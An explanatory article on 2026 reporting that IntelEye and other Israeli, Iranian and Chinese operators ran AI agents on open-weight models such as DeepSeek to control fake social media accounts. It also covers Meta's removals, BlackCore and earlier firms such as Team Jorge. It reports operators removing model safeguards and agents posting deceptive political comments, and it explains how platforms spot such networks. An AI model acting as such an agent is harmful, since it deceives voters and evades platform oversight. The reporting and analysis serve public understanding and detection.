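# IntelEye and the Israeli companies in the September 2026 report on AI-run bot accounts

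## The New York Times report of 18 September 2026

On 18 September 2026 The New York Times reported that IntelEye, a private company in Tel Aviv, had given artificial intelligence control of fake social media accounts that posted about Israeli politics. Israel was due to hold a general election in October. Former employees of NSO Group, the Israeli firm behind the Pegasus spyware, founded IntelEye in 2023. The article also covered a campaign by a second private Israeli company and operations by state-backed groups in Iran and China.

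The Times presented all of these as influence campaigns, meaning organised attempts to shift public debate while hiding who is behind them. IntelEye rejects that label and calls its work defensive research, which means testing how people can misuse a technology so that the misuse can be detected or prevented.

### Agents and open-weight models

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose and carry out a series of actions without a prompt for each step. An operator gives the agent a goal, such as keeping an account active in arguments about an election, and connects it to a browser or an app. The model reads the screen and picks an action, perhaps replying to a post. The software performs that action and sends the result back to the model, which picks the next action. One person can start hundreds of these agents and leave them running.

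According to Al Bayan's *US Intelligence Dismantles an Iranian "AI Agent" Network on Social Media* (2026), an Emirati newspaper's summary in Arabic, security officials saw the danger in agents' ability to do more than write posts. When a model only writes a misleading post, a person still has to open an account, publish the post and argue with the people who reply. An agent can do those jobs too. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), an English dispatch from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes hundreds of agents that set up networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated their messages.

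Kyle Crichton, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave the Times a reason for concern beyond numbers. He said agents "have an ability to blend in and look more like a human user", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). A platform can easily find a simple bot network that repeats one sentence from five hundred accounts by searching for that sentence, but an agent can respond to the specific post in front of it and word each reply differently. Crichton was describing what agents can do in general, though. Security researchers called these campaigns relatively crude, and IntelEye's co-founder said that its agents had not had much success with their comments.

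The campaigns ran on Chinese open-weight models, which the press usually calls "open-source". Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, then modify the model and run it on their own suitable hardware with freely available software. IntelEye used DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name.

With a closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on the company's servers. Every request passes through those servers, so the company can inspect the traffic and block customers who break its rules. A downloaded copy has no customer account attached. Daniel Adelson, the New York correspondent of the Israeli news site Ynet, concludes in *"Especially Disturbing and Dangerous"* (2026) that no technology company can "pull the plug" on such a copy. According to Al Bayan, Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings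 Institution, made the milder point that running a model independently reduces the developer's ability to intervene. Both points apply only to copies that people run themselves. DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, where it can block users much as OpenAI can.

The maker of a closed model has a chance to notice and stop its use for propaganda, which the maker of a downloaded model mostly lacks. On 8 October 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had acted against two influence operations that had used its technology. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down both, one from Russia and one from Iran. Propagandists do still use closed models. Renée DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Claude to draft the doctrine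 for their influence campaigns.

Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Anyone with a model's weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Press accounts differ on how far the operators went. Al Bayan attributes to US officials the claim that operators disabled safeguards in a number of cases, while Adelson says they removed them in all cases. IsraelInfo's *NYT: China, Iran and Israel Are Building Autonomous Bot Armies* (2026), a Russian-language summary from Israel, says the models lacked barriers against this kind of use. The difference matters for IntelEye because its co-founder Maor Sellek spoke of testing "models with insufficient safeguards", which could mean that DeepSeek did the task without modification.

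### Who stands behind each claim

Much of the article relies on unnamed sources. Anadolu's *China, Iran and Israel Alleged to Have Run AI Influence Campaigns* (2026), a Turkish-language report and the most careful of the summaries about sourcing, attributes the overall picture to security researchers and to US officials who did not want to be named. US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security experts investigated who was responsible, and traced the Iranian and Chinese operations to state-backed groups and the Israeli campaigns to private companies. Anadolu and The Express Tribune both report that conclusion without the technical evidence for it.

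The Iranian campaign worried the officials and researchers most. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, posted memes and material critical of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. They were active in the first half of 2026 and drew nearly 80,000 followers, though follower counts don't show whether the accounts changed anyone's mind. The officials said China tried similar methods, but Anadolu notes that the scope of the Chinese campaign remained undisclosed.

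The evidence about IntelEye is firmer. The initial link comes from two people familiar with the Israeli campaigns, and Anadolu points out that the article disclosed neither their jobs nor their countries. That would be weak evidence on its own, but Sellek confirmed to the Times that the company had put agents in charge of accounts, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said that it had detected and removed most of the accounts in the operation, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary on the site ChinaTechNews. There is therefore no serious doubt that the accounts existed and that IntelEye controlled them. Their purpose is less certain, because the detailed explanation comes from Sellek, who had an obvious interest in how it sounded.

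The claim that the activity was new also comes from the officials, and some outlets stated it more strongly than others. The Express Tribune describes the activity as among the first known cases in which agents on Chinese models handled nearly all of an influence campaign. The Jerusalem Post also calls it "one of the first" but says the agents handled every stage. Anadolu's Turkish report calls it the first. Adelson's brief for Ynet, *New York Times: Iran, China and Private Companies From Israel Operate "Bot Armies"* (2026), says the bots work entirely on their own. The most cautious wording is probably closest to what the officials said, since summaries drop qualifications far more often than they add them. IntelEye's case does not fit the strongest version because Sellek said the company bought its accounts, so the agents did not have to create them.

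### One company in Tel Aviv and a second without a name

The US investigators traced the Israeli campaigns to two private firms. The coverage names only one of them, IntelEye, and outlets report different details about it, which makes the count hard to follow. *The New Bot Army* (2026), from Walla, another large Israeli news site, leads with the company's confirmation that it used DeepSeek. Other versions lead with the city or the number of accounts. The table lists the details each one gives about the Israeli company it describes.

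| Version | Company named | City | Number of accounts | Model | Subject of the posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Jerusalem Post, 19 September | IntelEye | Tel Aviv | About 1,000 | DeepSeek | The coming election; for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu |
| Adelson, Ynet brief, 18 September | IntelEye | Tel Aviv | About 1,000 | Not named | Israeli politics; for and against Netanyahu |
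| Adelson, longer Ynet article, headline and subheading, 18 September | None | Tel Aviv | 1,000 | Not named | The election |
| Walla, headline and summary, 19 September | IntelEye | Not given | No figure for IntelEye | DeepSeek | Not given |
| Anadolu, in Turkish, 19 September | IntelEye | Tel Aviv | "Thousands" | Not named | The election; for and against Netanyahu |
| Al Bayan, 18 September | None | Not given | "Thousands" | DeepSeek | Not given |

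The unnamed Tel Aviv company with a thousand accounts in the subheading of Adelson's longer article is IntelEye. Adelson's brief, which Ynet published less than an hour before the longer article, identifies the company with about 1,000 accounts as IntelEye of Tel Aviv, and The Jerusalem Post connects the name, the city, the number of accounts and the DeepSeek model. Walla's summary mentions IntelEye and DeepSeek but not the city or the thousand accounts, so a reader who combines it with the subheading can easily mistake this one company for the two private firms in the Times investigation. The anonymous company in Al Bayan is almost certainly IntelEye too, since it admitted using DeepSeek and gave the same explanation of a defensive test.

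The different figures, "about 1,000" and "thousands", do not point to a second company either. Sellek told the Times that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 were operational. "Thousands" fits the number bought, while 1,000 is the better figure for accounts the agents could use. Sellek's statement that IntelEye bought the accounts also clarifies Adelson's subheading, in which the agents "take over" a thousand accounts. Readers could take that phrase to mean that hackers stole real people's profiles.

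Some versions make the opposite mistake and obscure the second company. The headline of Adelson's longer article mentions only "the Israeli company" at the centre of the affair. The brief first refers to private companies but then describes only IntelEye, which could suggest that IntelEye was responsible for everything on the Israeli side. The Express Tribune correctly reports two Israeli campaigns, both attributed to private companies and one linked to IntelEye.

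Some coverage also blurs which operators used which model. Gali Fialkov (2026), in *DeepSeek's AI Agents*, an article for the Israeli technology site People and Computers, writes that Iran, China and the Israeli companies all used DeepSeek. The Jerusalem Post describes the campaigns in general as using Chinese open-source models and names DeepSeek only for IntelEye. The Jerusalem Post's version is safer because IntelEye is the only operator that publicly confirmed which model it used.

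Several headlines also named Israel rather than the private companies. Anadolu and IsraelInfo both list Israel next to China and Iran, as though the three governments had done the same thing, but correct this further down. IsraelInfo goes further than most and reports, citing the newspaper's sources in US intelligence, that the Israeli companies had no connection to the state. If the sources are right, this rules out a government operation. Anadolu, The Express Tribune and IsraelInfo do not name the second company or give the number of accounts or political subject of its campaign. The published reporting attributes the thousand accounts and the posts for and against Netanyahu to IntelEye.

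## IntelEye and the thousand AI-run accounts

IntelEye is a small Tel Aviv company that collects and analyses information from the internet. Startupim, a database of Israeli start-ups, lists an incorporation date of 1 June 2023 and three co-founders: Maor Sellek (chief executive and chief technology officer), Ziv Haba, and Oshrat Kakon Faribai (head of business development). *INTELEYE LTD*, an undated directory entry from Innovation Israel, the government agency that funds industrial research, has the same registration number and lists seven employees.

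The company specialises in open-source intelligence, which means gathering information from sources anyone can look at, such as social media, forums and public records. IntelEye also monitors the dark web, the sites that people can reach only with software that hides their location. Its intended customers include governments, police forces and companies that investigate fraud. Both profiles also mention de-anonymisation, which means working out who is behind an anonymous account. Such a company has an obvious reason to study how fake accounts behave, and it probably knows better than most what gives them away.

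### Ties to NSO Group and the Israeli government

Several people around IntelEye came from NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware secretly infects phones and lets NSO's customers read their contents. After journalists and human rights groups exposed abuses involving Pegasus, the US government blacklisted NSO. NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, resigned in August 2022.

It is unclear whether Hulio later invested in IntelEye. Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, an investigation for the US news site The Intercept, found conflicting statements from the company. In April 2024, Israel's largest newspaper reported that an IntelEye co-founder had named Hulio, a former NSO colleague, as an investor. Another IntelEye official later told The Intercept that Hulio was not a shareholder and refused to clarify further.

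Both statements could be true. Someone can invest in a young company without being a shareholder, by lending it money that later converts into shares or by investing through a fund that holds the shares in its own name. The official may also have been contradicting the co-founder. Either way, the statements date from two years before the fake accounts and are not evidence that Hulio had anything to do with the accounts.

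Gee describes IntelEye as doing "direct, offensive intelligence work" and writes that it reportedly uncovered identifying information at the Israeli government's request. "Offensive" here means collecting information about other people rather than protecting a customer's own systems. Gee also counts IntelEye among the companies supporting Israel's war effort, along with NSO and Dream Security, an AI company that Hulio launched after leaving NSO. IntelEye also has a more routine link to the government. According to the Innovation Israel entry, it won a place in 2023 in a scheme to get more Israeli companies into Horizon, the European Union's research programme.

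Given this history, IsraelInfo's claim that the Israeli companies had no connection to the state is too broad. The Times article, which ChinaTechNews republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), claims only that private companies were behind the Israeli campaigns. A private company can have government customers and still run a project that the government neither ordered nor knew about. There is no public evidence that the Israeli government had any part in the accounts.

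### Ten thousand accounts, of which one in ten worked

IntelEye ran the accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X over the summer of 2026. The accounts posted about an election that Al-Monitor (2026) dates to 27 October. According to The Jerusalem Post, Sellek told the Times that the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave AI agents control of them.

Account sellers either register accounts in bulk or collect existing ones, then give the buyer the login details. The buyer skips registration, where platforms make many of their checks, such as asking a new user to confirm a phone number. An older account with some past activity also looks more like a real person's than a new one does.

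State-linked operators seem to have reached the same conclusion. The US defence contractor Two Six Technologies studied Russian and Chinese networks on X from 2024 to 2026. Its paper, *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, found that the networks were reusing old accounts for new campaigns and that few were using AI agents to open new ones. The company suggests that the operators may lack the skills to use agents this way, or that X may be well enough protected against them.

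A platform may notice that an account has been sold when someone logs in from a new device in a new country, then changes the password, and then suddenly starts posting about Israeli politics after months of silence. Each of these changes is ordinary on its own, since people buy phones and move house, but it is much less ordinary for thousands of accounts to go through the same changes in the same few weeks.

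Sellek described buying 10,000 accounts, but a US security official briefed on the campaign told the Times that the agents had *created* thousands of accounts. The purchase is better supported for now, mainly because Sellek is a named source with direct knowledge, and also because the admission is unflattering. The official may have been simplifying, since accounts that a seller registered in bulk and accounts that an agent registered may look much the same from outside. But if the official is right, IntelEye's agents got through the platforms' registration checks thousands of times, which would be a more impressive technical feat than the one Sellek described.

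Neither version involves IntelEye breaking into other people's accounts, despite the phrase "take over" in Adelson's subheading. Some of the accounts may still have once belonged to real people, because account sellers deal in stolen accounts as well as newly registered ones. IntelEye's supplier is not public.

Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts were operational, so each working account cost IntelEye about ten times its purchase price. The published versions of Sellek's remarks do not explain what happened to the other 9,000. If the platforms locked them, the platforms' defences stopped most of the operation before it started. If the seller supplied accounts that were already dead, the low figure reflects the quality of the accounts and is weak evidence about those defences. Or perhaps about 1,000 were working when IntelEye counted, and the platforms had already removed others that had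 worked for a while, so the total number that ever posted was higher.

IntelEye bought a large number of accounts even by the standards of governments, but far fewer worked. Two Six Technologies counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts on X for China and about as many for Russia. If IntelEye's 1,000 working accounts were spread evenly over the four platforms, about 250 were on X, or 2 to 5 per cent of what either country had there. However, IntelEye's accounts all focused on the politics of a country of about ten million people, so they were joining a smaller conversation.

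### What the agents did with the accounts

No public information shows which DeepSeek model the agents ran on, or whether IntelEye ran it on its own machines or through DeepSeek's online service, where DeepSeek could have blocked IntelEye.

Press summaries disagree about the safeguards. The original Times article, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), reports that operators had turned them off in "most" cases, so IntelEye could be an exception.

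Handing control to agents mainly saves labour. Seven employees sharing a thousand accounts would have about 140 each, far more than anyone could run convincingly by hand. There may have been far fewer agents than accounts, since the same software can operate one account after another.

Because agents can vary their wording, a platform learns more from how the accounts behave than from their comments. Accounts run from the same group of machines often share internet connections or software settings, and they may all be active when most Israelis are asleep. An operator can disguise some of this, but doing so consistently is harder for a thousand accounts than for one.

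#### Comments to raise engagement

Sellek said the agents commented on posts to boost engagement, the platforms' term for likes, replies, shares and similar reactions. The platforms' ranking systems treat engagement as a sign of interest and tend to show posts with more of it to more people. A fake account's comment can therefore put a message in front of people already reading a post and also help the post reach others.

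According to the US official, the accounts responded to posts and comments about the election. This is a sensible approach for a new network, because posts from an account with no followers may go unread, while a reply under a popular post reaches that post's audience. But platforms can look for groups of accounts that repeatedly reply under the same posts within minutes of each other. This pattern is weak evidence on its own, since a politician's real supporters also reply to the same posts, but it is much stronger if the accounts also share machines.

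#### Posts for and against Netanyahu

Nobody has published the proportions of posts for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The US official's description is consistent with both an even split and a split of nine hundred accounts to a hundred.

Posting on both sides could serve different purposes. Someone testing a model might want to see whether it would write propaganda for anyone who asked. Someone trying to inflame an argument would also need posts on both sides, as would a company with clients on opposing sides.

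The side a post appears to take is also a poor guide to whom it helps, because fake attacks on a politician can be useful to that politician's supporters. Al-Monitor describes an account under the name "Daniel Omer" that used an image to wish Netanyahu the same fate as Nicolae Ceausescu, the Romanian dictator whom soldiers executed in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters circulated the image widely as proof of incitement against the prime minister. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks fake accounts, concluded that the account appeared to belong to an Iranian influence operation. The case has no reported link to IntelEye.

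A platform can identify a network more easily when its accounts take opposing sides than when they agree. Two accounts that support the same candidate from the same machine might belong to a married couple. But if dozens of accounts on one group of machines alternately attack and defend Netanyahu, a single operator is by far the most likely explanation.

### How much a thousand accounts could post

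IntelEye has not disclosed how often the accounts commented, so any estimate of the volume depends on an assumed rate. The total is the number of working accounts times the comments each leaves per day times the days it stays active. The table uses Sellek's figure of 1,000 accounts with three assumed rates. The other assumptions are that every account stays active for 30 days and that a person would need one minute to read a post and write a comment.

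| Assumed comments per account per day | Comments per day | Comments in 30 days | People needed to do it by hand, working eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 60,000 | About 4 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 300,000 | About 21 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 1,500,000 | About 104 |

If each account posted two comments a day, a small team could do the same work without AI, although switching between a thousand accounts would slow them down a lot. At ten a day, a small team could not keep up, because seven people who did nothing else for eight hours would write 3,360 comments, about a third of the accounts' output.

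The highest rate, fifty comments a day, is probably the least realistic, because an account that posts that often about one election is easy to notice. Two Six Technologies also found that the Russian and Chinese accounts it followed had halved their output between 2024 and 2026. Removals would lower the totals further. If platforms removed each account after ten days, a thousand accounts at ten comments a day would post 100,000 comments instead of 300,000.

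None of these figures measures how many people read the comments. Ten thousand comments spread over ten thousand posts would go almost unnoticed, but a hundred comments under each of a hundred popular posts would be enough to change how those discussions look to someone scrolling through them. A researcher would need to know where the comments were posted to tell these cases apart.

### What Sellek told the Times

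Sellek disputes the purpose of the operation but confirms most of the facts. "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," Sellek told the Times. Sellek said the company's work with DeepSeek was defensive research and testing, intended to understand how people could misuse models with insufficient safeguards and to get better at detecting that misuse.

Some outlets stated the disputed part as fact. The Jerusalem Post writes that IntelEye operated the accounts "to manipulate political discourse", which is a claim about intent. The US official's description in the Times covers only actions: the accounts responded to discussions of the election and posted for and against Netanyahu. Sellek's statement is compatible with that description, except for the official's claim that the agents created the accounts. This doesn't settle whether "research" is a fair name for the activity.

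Sellek also said the agents were not very successful at boosting engagement. The published remarks include no figures or definition of success. Readers may have ignored the comments, or the platforms may have hidden or removed them before many people saw them. The admission is convenient for a company that wants the affair to seem harmless, but it matches the view of the investigators, who called the campaigns crude and had no reason to help IntelEye.

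Engagement is weak evidence of whether the comments had an effect. People read far more comments than they answer, so comments with little engagement could still have influenced readers. DiResta considers it an open question whether influence campaigns, including those that use AI agents, change public opinion at all.

### What the platforms did

According to the US official, social media companies and US intelligence noticed IntelEye's activities earlier in 2026, before the public did. Meta said it removed most of the accounts, but this can apply only to accounts on Facebook and Instagram. It is unclear from the coverage what TikTok and X did.

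Meta's removals are good evidence that a platform can find agent-run accounts, at least crude ones. They are weaker evidence of how well Meta's defences work, because that depends on when Meta caught the accounts. If it caught them in their first week, most of the comments in the table above never appeared. If it caught them in September, after a full summer of posting, the removals made little difference. Meta may also have had help from the other investigators.

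### What is not public

Several facts that would help to judge the operation are missing from the published accounts:

- The dates on which the accounts started and stopped posting. "Over the summer" could mean three weeks or three months.
- The posts themselves, along with the names of the accounts and the language they wrote in. Without examples, outside researchers cannot check how convincing the agents were or whether their posts contained falsehoods.
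- How the accounts were divided among the four platforms, and how many supported or opposed Netanyahu.
- Whether IntelEye told the platforms about the test before, during or after it.
- A client, if there was one. Sellek's explanation implies that IntelEye was working for itself, and nobody has named a customer. The answer could have legal consequences: Israeli police had written to companies that promote content on social media, warning that they could be liable if they helped to conceal clients or manipulate political support, as ynet's *Israel Police warns tech firms against election influence operations* reports.
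- Any measure of reach. There is no follower count for IntelEye's accounts, as there is for the Iranian ones. It would miss much of their audience anyway, because people who read a comment under someone else's post do not need to follow the account that wrote it. The platforms could count how many times their users saw the comments, and they have not published that number.

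## The second Israeli company and what Meta reported about Israel

US investigators traced a second company along with IntelEye, but it remains unnamed. Coverage of the Times investigation also leaves out what the company's agents posted, whom they were trying to reach and whether the company had a client. No reply from the company has appeared.

The company presumably used a Chinese open-weight model, as the other operators did, but which one is unknown. The case against it is much weaker than the one against IntelEye because it rests entirely on the investigators' conclusion.

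According to IsraelInfo, the Times article noted that Israel also featured in Meta's latest report on dangerous activity on its platforms. Meta published its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) on 27 August, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), about three weeks before the Times article. Despite the "H2" in its title, the report mainly covers investigations from the first half of the year.

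### The Israeli network that Meta removed

One chapter of the report deals with coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Meta's term for networks of fake accounts working together to mislead people about who is speaking. Only one network in that chapter came from Israel. (The report also covers Bindecy, an Israeli spyware vendor, but that is a separate matter.)

Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Facebook Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to the Israeli network, 1,263 in all. The total for the chapter's eight other case studies combined was 402. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts, and about 32,500 followed at least one of its Pages. The network was also active on TikTok, X and its own websites, so Meta's figures understate its size.

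The operators spent only about $100 on advertising, compared with about $27,600 for one of the Russian networks in the same chapter, and relied on fake comments instead. Their main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations, political activists and other civic-minded groups. Clusters of cruder, automated accounts commented on the main accounts' posts to make them look popular. The operators called this method "Mother-Child", presumably with the main accounts as the mothers.

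The network targeted eight countries with quite different messages:

- In France it criticised candidates before the municipal elections of March 2026 and spread claims about the "Islamization" of the country.
- In the United Kingdom and Australia, as in France, it ran campaigns against immigrants and Muslims.
- In Togo and Gabon it posted partisan content.
- In Iran and Angola it attacked the government.
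- In the United States it aimed a small cluster of bots at the New York City mayoral campaign. These accounts posted in local Facebook groups and left comments.

Meta concluded that this was an influence-for-hire operation, a business that runs influence campaigns for paying clients, and that it probably had several clients. The targets support this, because they included both party politics in Gabon and the mayor of New York, and it seems unlikely that a single client would care about both.

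Meta traced the network to "individuals based in Israel" but did not name a company, as it had in 2024 with the Tel Aviv firm Stoic. Perhaps this time Meta could identify some of the people involved but lacked enough evidence to link them to a company.

### AI inside automated systems

Meta found some use of generative AI in every network it described in the chapter. The simplest use was generating profile photos. Other operators produced text, images and video for the same invented person. For example, a Russian network created fake analysts for a fake think tank and had them speak to the camera. Meta considers this near-universal use a real change from a year earlier.

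The Jerusalem Post quotes Meta's broader claim that AI is now "embedded within automated systems" that make and distribute content with minimal human intervention. Meta's own wording is more careful. It describes operators as "experimenting" with such tools, and writes that these developments "suggest" a shift from using AI to generate content to building it into the systems that run the operation. It also limits the claim to minimal human intervention "per unit of output", which means that each comment takes very little human work, but people may still choose the targets, invent the personas and deal with clients.

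Meta writes that it disrupted several networks of this kind and describes "one commercial operation based in Israel" as an example. This is almost certainly the network above, since the two descriptions share several phrases and the chapter has no other Israeli case. The operation connected its accounts to an AI platform through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A program could send the platform the text of a new post, receive a comment that suited the post, publish it from a fake account, and then request a different comment for the next account.

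This is less than the Times investigation described. In the simplest such system, an ordinary program decides when to comment and from which account, and the language model only writes the comments. An AI agent makes at least some of those decisions itself. Meta does not explain who or what made those decisions in the Israeli network, so the evidence supports automated commenting but does not show whether agents were involved.

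Elsewhere in the report, Meta writes that it had not yet seen hostile operators use agents "extensively at scale". It also considers full automation difficult, for much the same technical and organisational reasons that slow down ordinary businesses. This doesn't contradict the Times, because a few crude campaigns with agents would not amount to extensive use, and IntelEye's accounts were active over the summer, mostly after the period the report covers.

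Meta published fairly limited evidence for the automation. It included a picture of comments from the fake accounts, but did not say how many comments there were, how many of the 1,263 items were automated, or which AI platform was used. Meta is still in a good position to know, because it can see account activity that outsiders cannot.

Meta's claim that its detection methods still work against AI deserves more caution. Meta bases this on having found these networks through their behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, but a report on the networks it caught can't show how many it missed. Meta also has an obvious interest in telling users and governments that its defences work.

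In the report's chapter on fraud, Meta also describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes the makers were probably storing them until they were old enough to look established. The 10,000 accounts that IntelEye bought are equal to less than 2 per cent of that number. Nothing connects IntelEye to the Pakistani accounts, but a buyer would evidently have had no trouble finding sellers.

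### Why the network is probably not IntelEye's

The Israeli network Meta reported looks similar to IntelEye's operation at first sight. Both came from Israel and used AI to write comments that would boost engagement. The network had 1,044 Instagram accounts, close to IntelEye's figure of about 1,000 working accounts.

The similar numbers are misleading, though. IntelEye's thousand accounts were spread over four platforms, while Meta counted 1,259 on Facebook and Instagram alone. IntelEye could have kept using accounts it considered non-operational, or Meta could have counted dead ones, but there are bigger differences.

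The most important difference is the audience. IntelEye's accounts posted about Israeli politics, and Israel is not among the eight countries Meta lists. The timing also doesn't match, because Meta's network was already active before the French elections in March. Meta's network mostly commented on posts from its own main accounts, while IntelEye's agents joined discussions that other people had started.

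Meta was therefore very probably not describing IntelEye's accounts. Meta told the Times that it had removed most of them, but none of the nine case studies in its report describes a network aimed at Israelis. The simplest explanation is that the removals came too late for the report, though Meta may also have removed the accounts under a different rule.

### A better match with BlackCore

The network resembles BlackCore's reported activities much more closely. *Research Note* (2026) by the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society, describes BlackCore as an Israeli influence-for-hire company with operations in several countries. TRT World reports that BlackCore called itself "an elite influence, cyber, and technology company" before it removed its online presence following questions from Reuters.

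Much of the public evidence comes from Viginum, the French government service that detects foreign online interference. In June 2026, Viginum said it suspected BlackCore of meddling in elections in France, New York City and Scotland, and of operating in Angola and Togo, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026). The table compares these suspicions with Meta's description.

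| Place | Meta's Israeli network | Reporting on BlackCore |
|---|---|---|
| France | Criticised candidates before the municipal elections | Suspected smear campaign against three candidates of the hard-left party France Unbowed |
| United States | Small cluster of bots aimed at the New York City mayoral campaign | Suspected meddling in a New York City election |
| United Kingdom | Messages against immigrants and Muslims | Linked accounts targeted John Swinney, Scotland's First Minister |
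| Togo | Partisan content | Suspected operations |
| Angola | Messages against the government | Accounts promoted the government; training for government employees |
| Gabon, Australia, Iran | Partisan, anti-immigrant and anti-government messages respectively | Not among the places that Reuters lists |

The French entry for BlackCore comes from The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of election interference in NYC, Scotland*. Two unrelated Israeli businesses would be unlikely to arrive independently at a combination as odd as France, New York, Togo and Angola in the same period. France alone would prove little, since several foreign operators target French elections.

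The main problem for the match is Angola, where Meta describes anti-government messages but the evidence on BlackCore suggests that it worked for the government's side. *Uíge* (2026), from the Angolan investigative news site Maka Angola, reports that Viginum identified 48 Facebook accounts that promoted government material and the ruling party, the MPLA. The accounts showed signs of being fake, including AI-generated images. Investigators also found a BlackCore web address containing "angola-plan". The Citizen Lab identified a BlackCore training programme for Angolan government employees that included launching a supervised influence operation.

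The conflict has several possible explanations. Meta's report covers Angola in one phrase, which may summarise the content wrongly. The operators could have run accounts that posed as critics to attract the government's opponents. A business with several clients might have worked on both sides, or Meta's network and BlackCore's could be separate operations that overlapped in some countries. It is hard to choose between these explanations without the posts.

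BlackCore's methods do not help much either. *Fakes, Bots and "Correct" Comments* (Antipov, 2026), a news item on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes BlackCore's product as a ready-made package of personas, content, artificial amplification and analytics. That description fits "Mother-Child" well, but it would also fit many other companies that sell fake accounts.

BlackCore probably had some connection to the network that Meta removed. Meta did not name BlackCore, so this is an inference from the targets. Better evidence may already exist, because Meta shares technical identifiers from the networks it removes with other researchers, who could compare them with the accounts and websites that Viginum and The Citizen Lab linked to BlackCore.

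### Whether the second company ran it

The second company in the Times investigation may have run the network in Meta's report. Both the company and the network were private Israeli operations that investigators were looking at in 2026. Those facts alone don't establish a match, because Israel has more than two companies in this business.

The Iranian part of the story provides some further support. Meta describes an Iranian network with about 79,400 followers that is almost certainly the Iranian campaign in the Times article, because the follower counts and methods match. Meta's case study notes only that AI generated some of the content and does not mention agents. So the Times seems to have taken at least one network that Meta had already exposed and added new information about how it worked. It could have done the same with the Israeli network, and the lack of any mention of agents in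 Meta's account of that network would not count against that possibility.

The choice of AI model does not settle the matter. Meta referred to an AI platform's API, which suggests that another company hosted the model, whereas the campaigns in the Times article ran on open-weight models. But DeepSeek's models, for example, are available both as open weights and through a hosted API, and Meta did not identify the platform.

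There are also reasons to doubt the match. IsraelInfo's summary mentions Meta's report as another example of Israeli activity, not as the source for either company's campaign. If the second company ran a network with 248,000 Instagram followers in eight countries, it is also strange that the coverage focused on IntelEye's thousand accounts, which had little success.

No published source identifies the second company as BlackCore. Reuters had reported on BlackCore in May, and The Citizen Lab published its findings the day before the Times article, so the Times would have had little reason to withhold a name that was already public. It may have lacked confirmation, but the omission makes it at least as plausible that the second company is a different one.

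## Earlier businesses that ran fake accounts for clients

Private businesses were running fake accounts for paying clients years before IntelEye bought any. Investigators have described four of these businesses in enough detail to compare them with the 2026 campaigns: Team Jorge and Stoic, both Israeli; an unnamed business that relied on Anthropic's Claude; and BlackCore.

Anyone who runs fake accounts has to make or buy them, write their posts, choose when and where they act, and publish the results. All four businesses used software for some of this work. US officials told the Times that the 2026 campaigns were among the first in which AI agents running on Chinese models did all of it. The earlier cases are a good way to test that claim.

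### Team Jorge

In February 2023 an international group of journalists exposed Tal Hanan, a former Israeli special forces operative who used the name "Jorge" and ran a business that offered to interfere in elections. According to Risky Business, a cybersecurity news outlet, three reporters posed as clients who wanted to delay an election in Africa, and Hanan's team pitched its services to them. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) set out the findings for Forbidden Stories, an organisation that continues the work of murdered journalists. Hanan denied "any wrongdoing", the Indian newspaper Udayavani reported.

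The team's main tool for social media was Advanced Impact Media Solutions, or AIMS. The Guardian (2023) reported that AIMS controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles. That is about thirty times as many as IntelEye had working. One of them, "Canaelan", was supposedly a blond man from Sheffield who tweeted about basketball, Taylor Swift and the price of a KitKat. Tweets like these make a fake profile look as if it belongs to a real person.

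AIMS could quickly create and direct such profiles and flood a platform with posts or comments, according to D+C, a German magazine on development policy. It worked from a few keywords, so an operator still had to choose the target and the message. The team was already talking to the undercover reporters in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so running tens of thousands of fake profiles evidently didn't require today's AI agents.

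The team's real clients and results are harder to establish. Hanan's side claimed to have worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns, 27 of them successfully. Even if true, that would prove little, because a consultant can achieve such a record by working mostly for favourites. *The Jorge Team*, from the Bulgarian investigative site Bird.bg, separates the team's claims from what the reporters could check. They verified that the team had access to political targets' message accounts and ran social media campaigns through fake accounts. The team also appears to have interfered in Kenya's 2022 presidential election.

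At the reporters' request, the team also spread a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on TikTok, had died. The test showed that the accounts worked but gave no evidence that they could swing an election. There is no good public measure of how many real people the AIMS profiles reached.

### Stoic

Stoic, a Tel Aviv firm, used OpenAI's models for much of its writing. In May 2024 OpenAI banned a group of the firm's accounts and published a case study, *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024). The texts attacked Hamas and Qatar and supported Israel. They also criticised India's ruling party, the BJP, and praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation.

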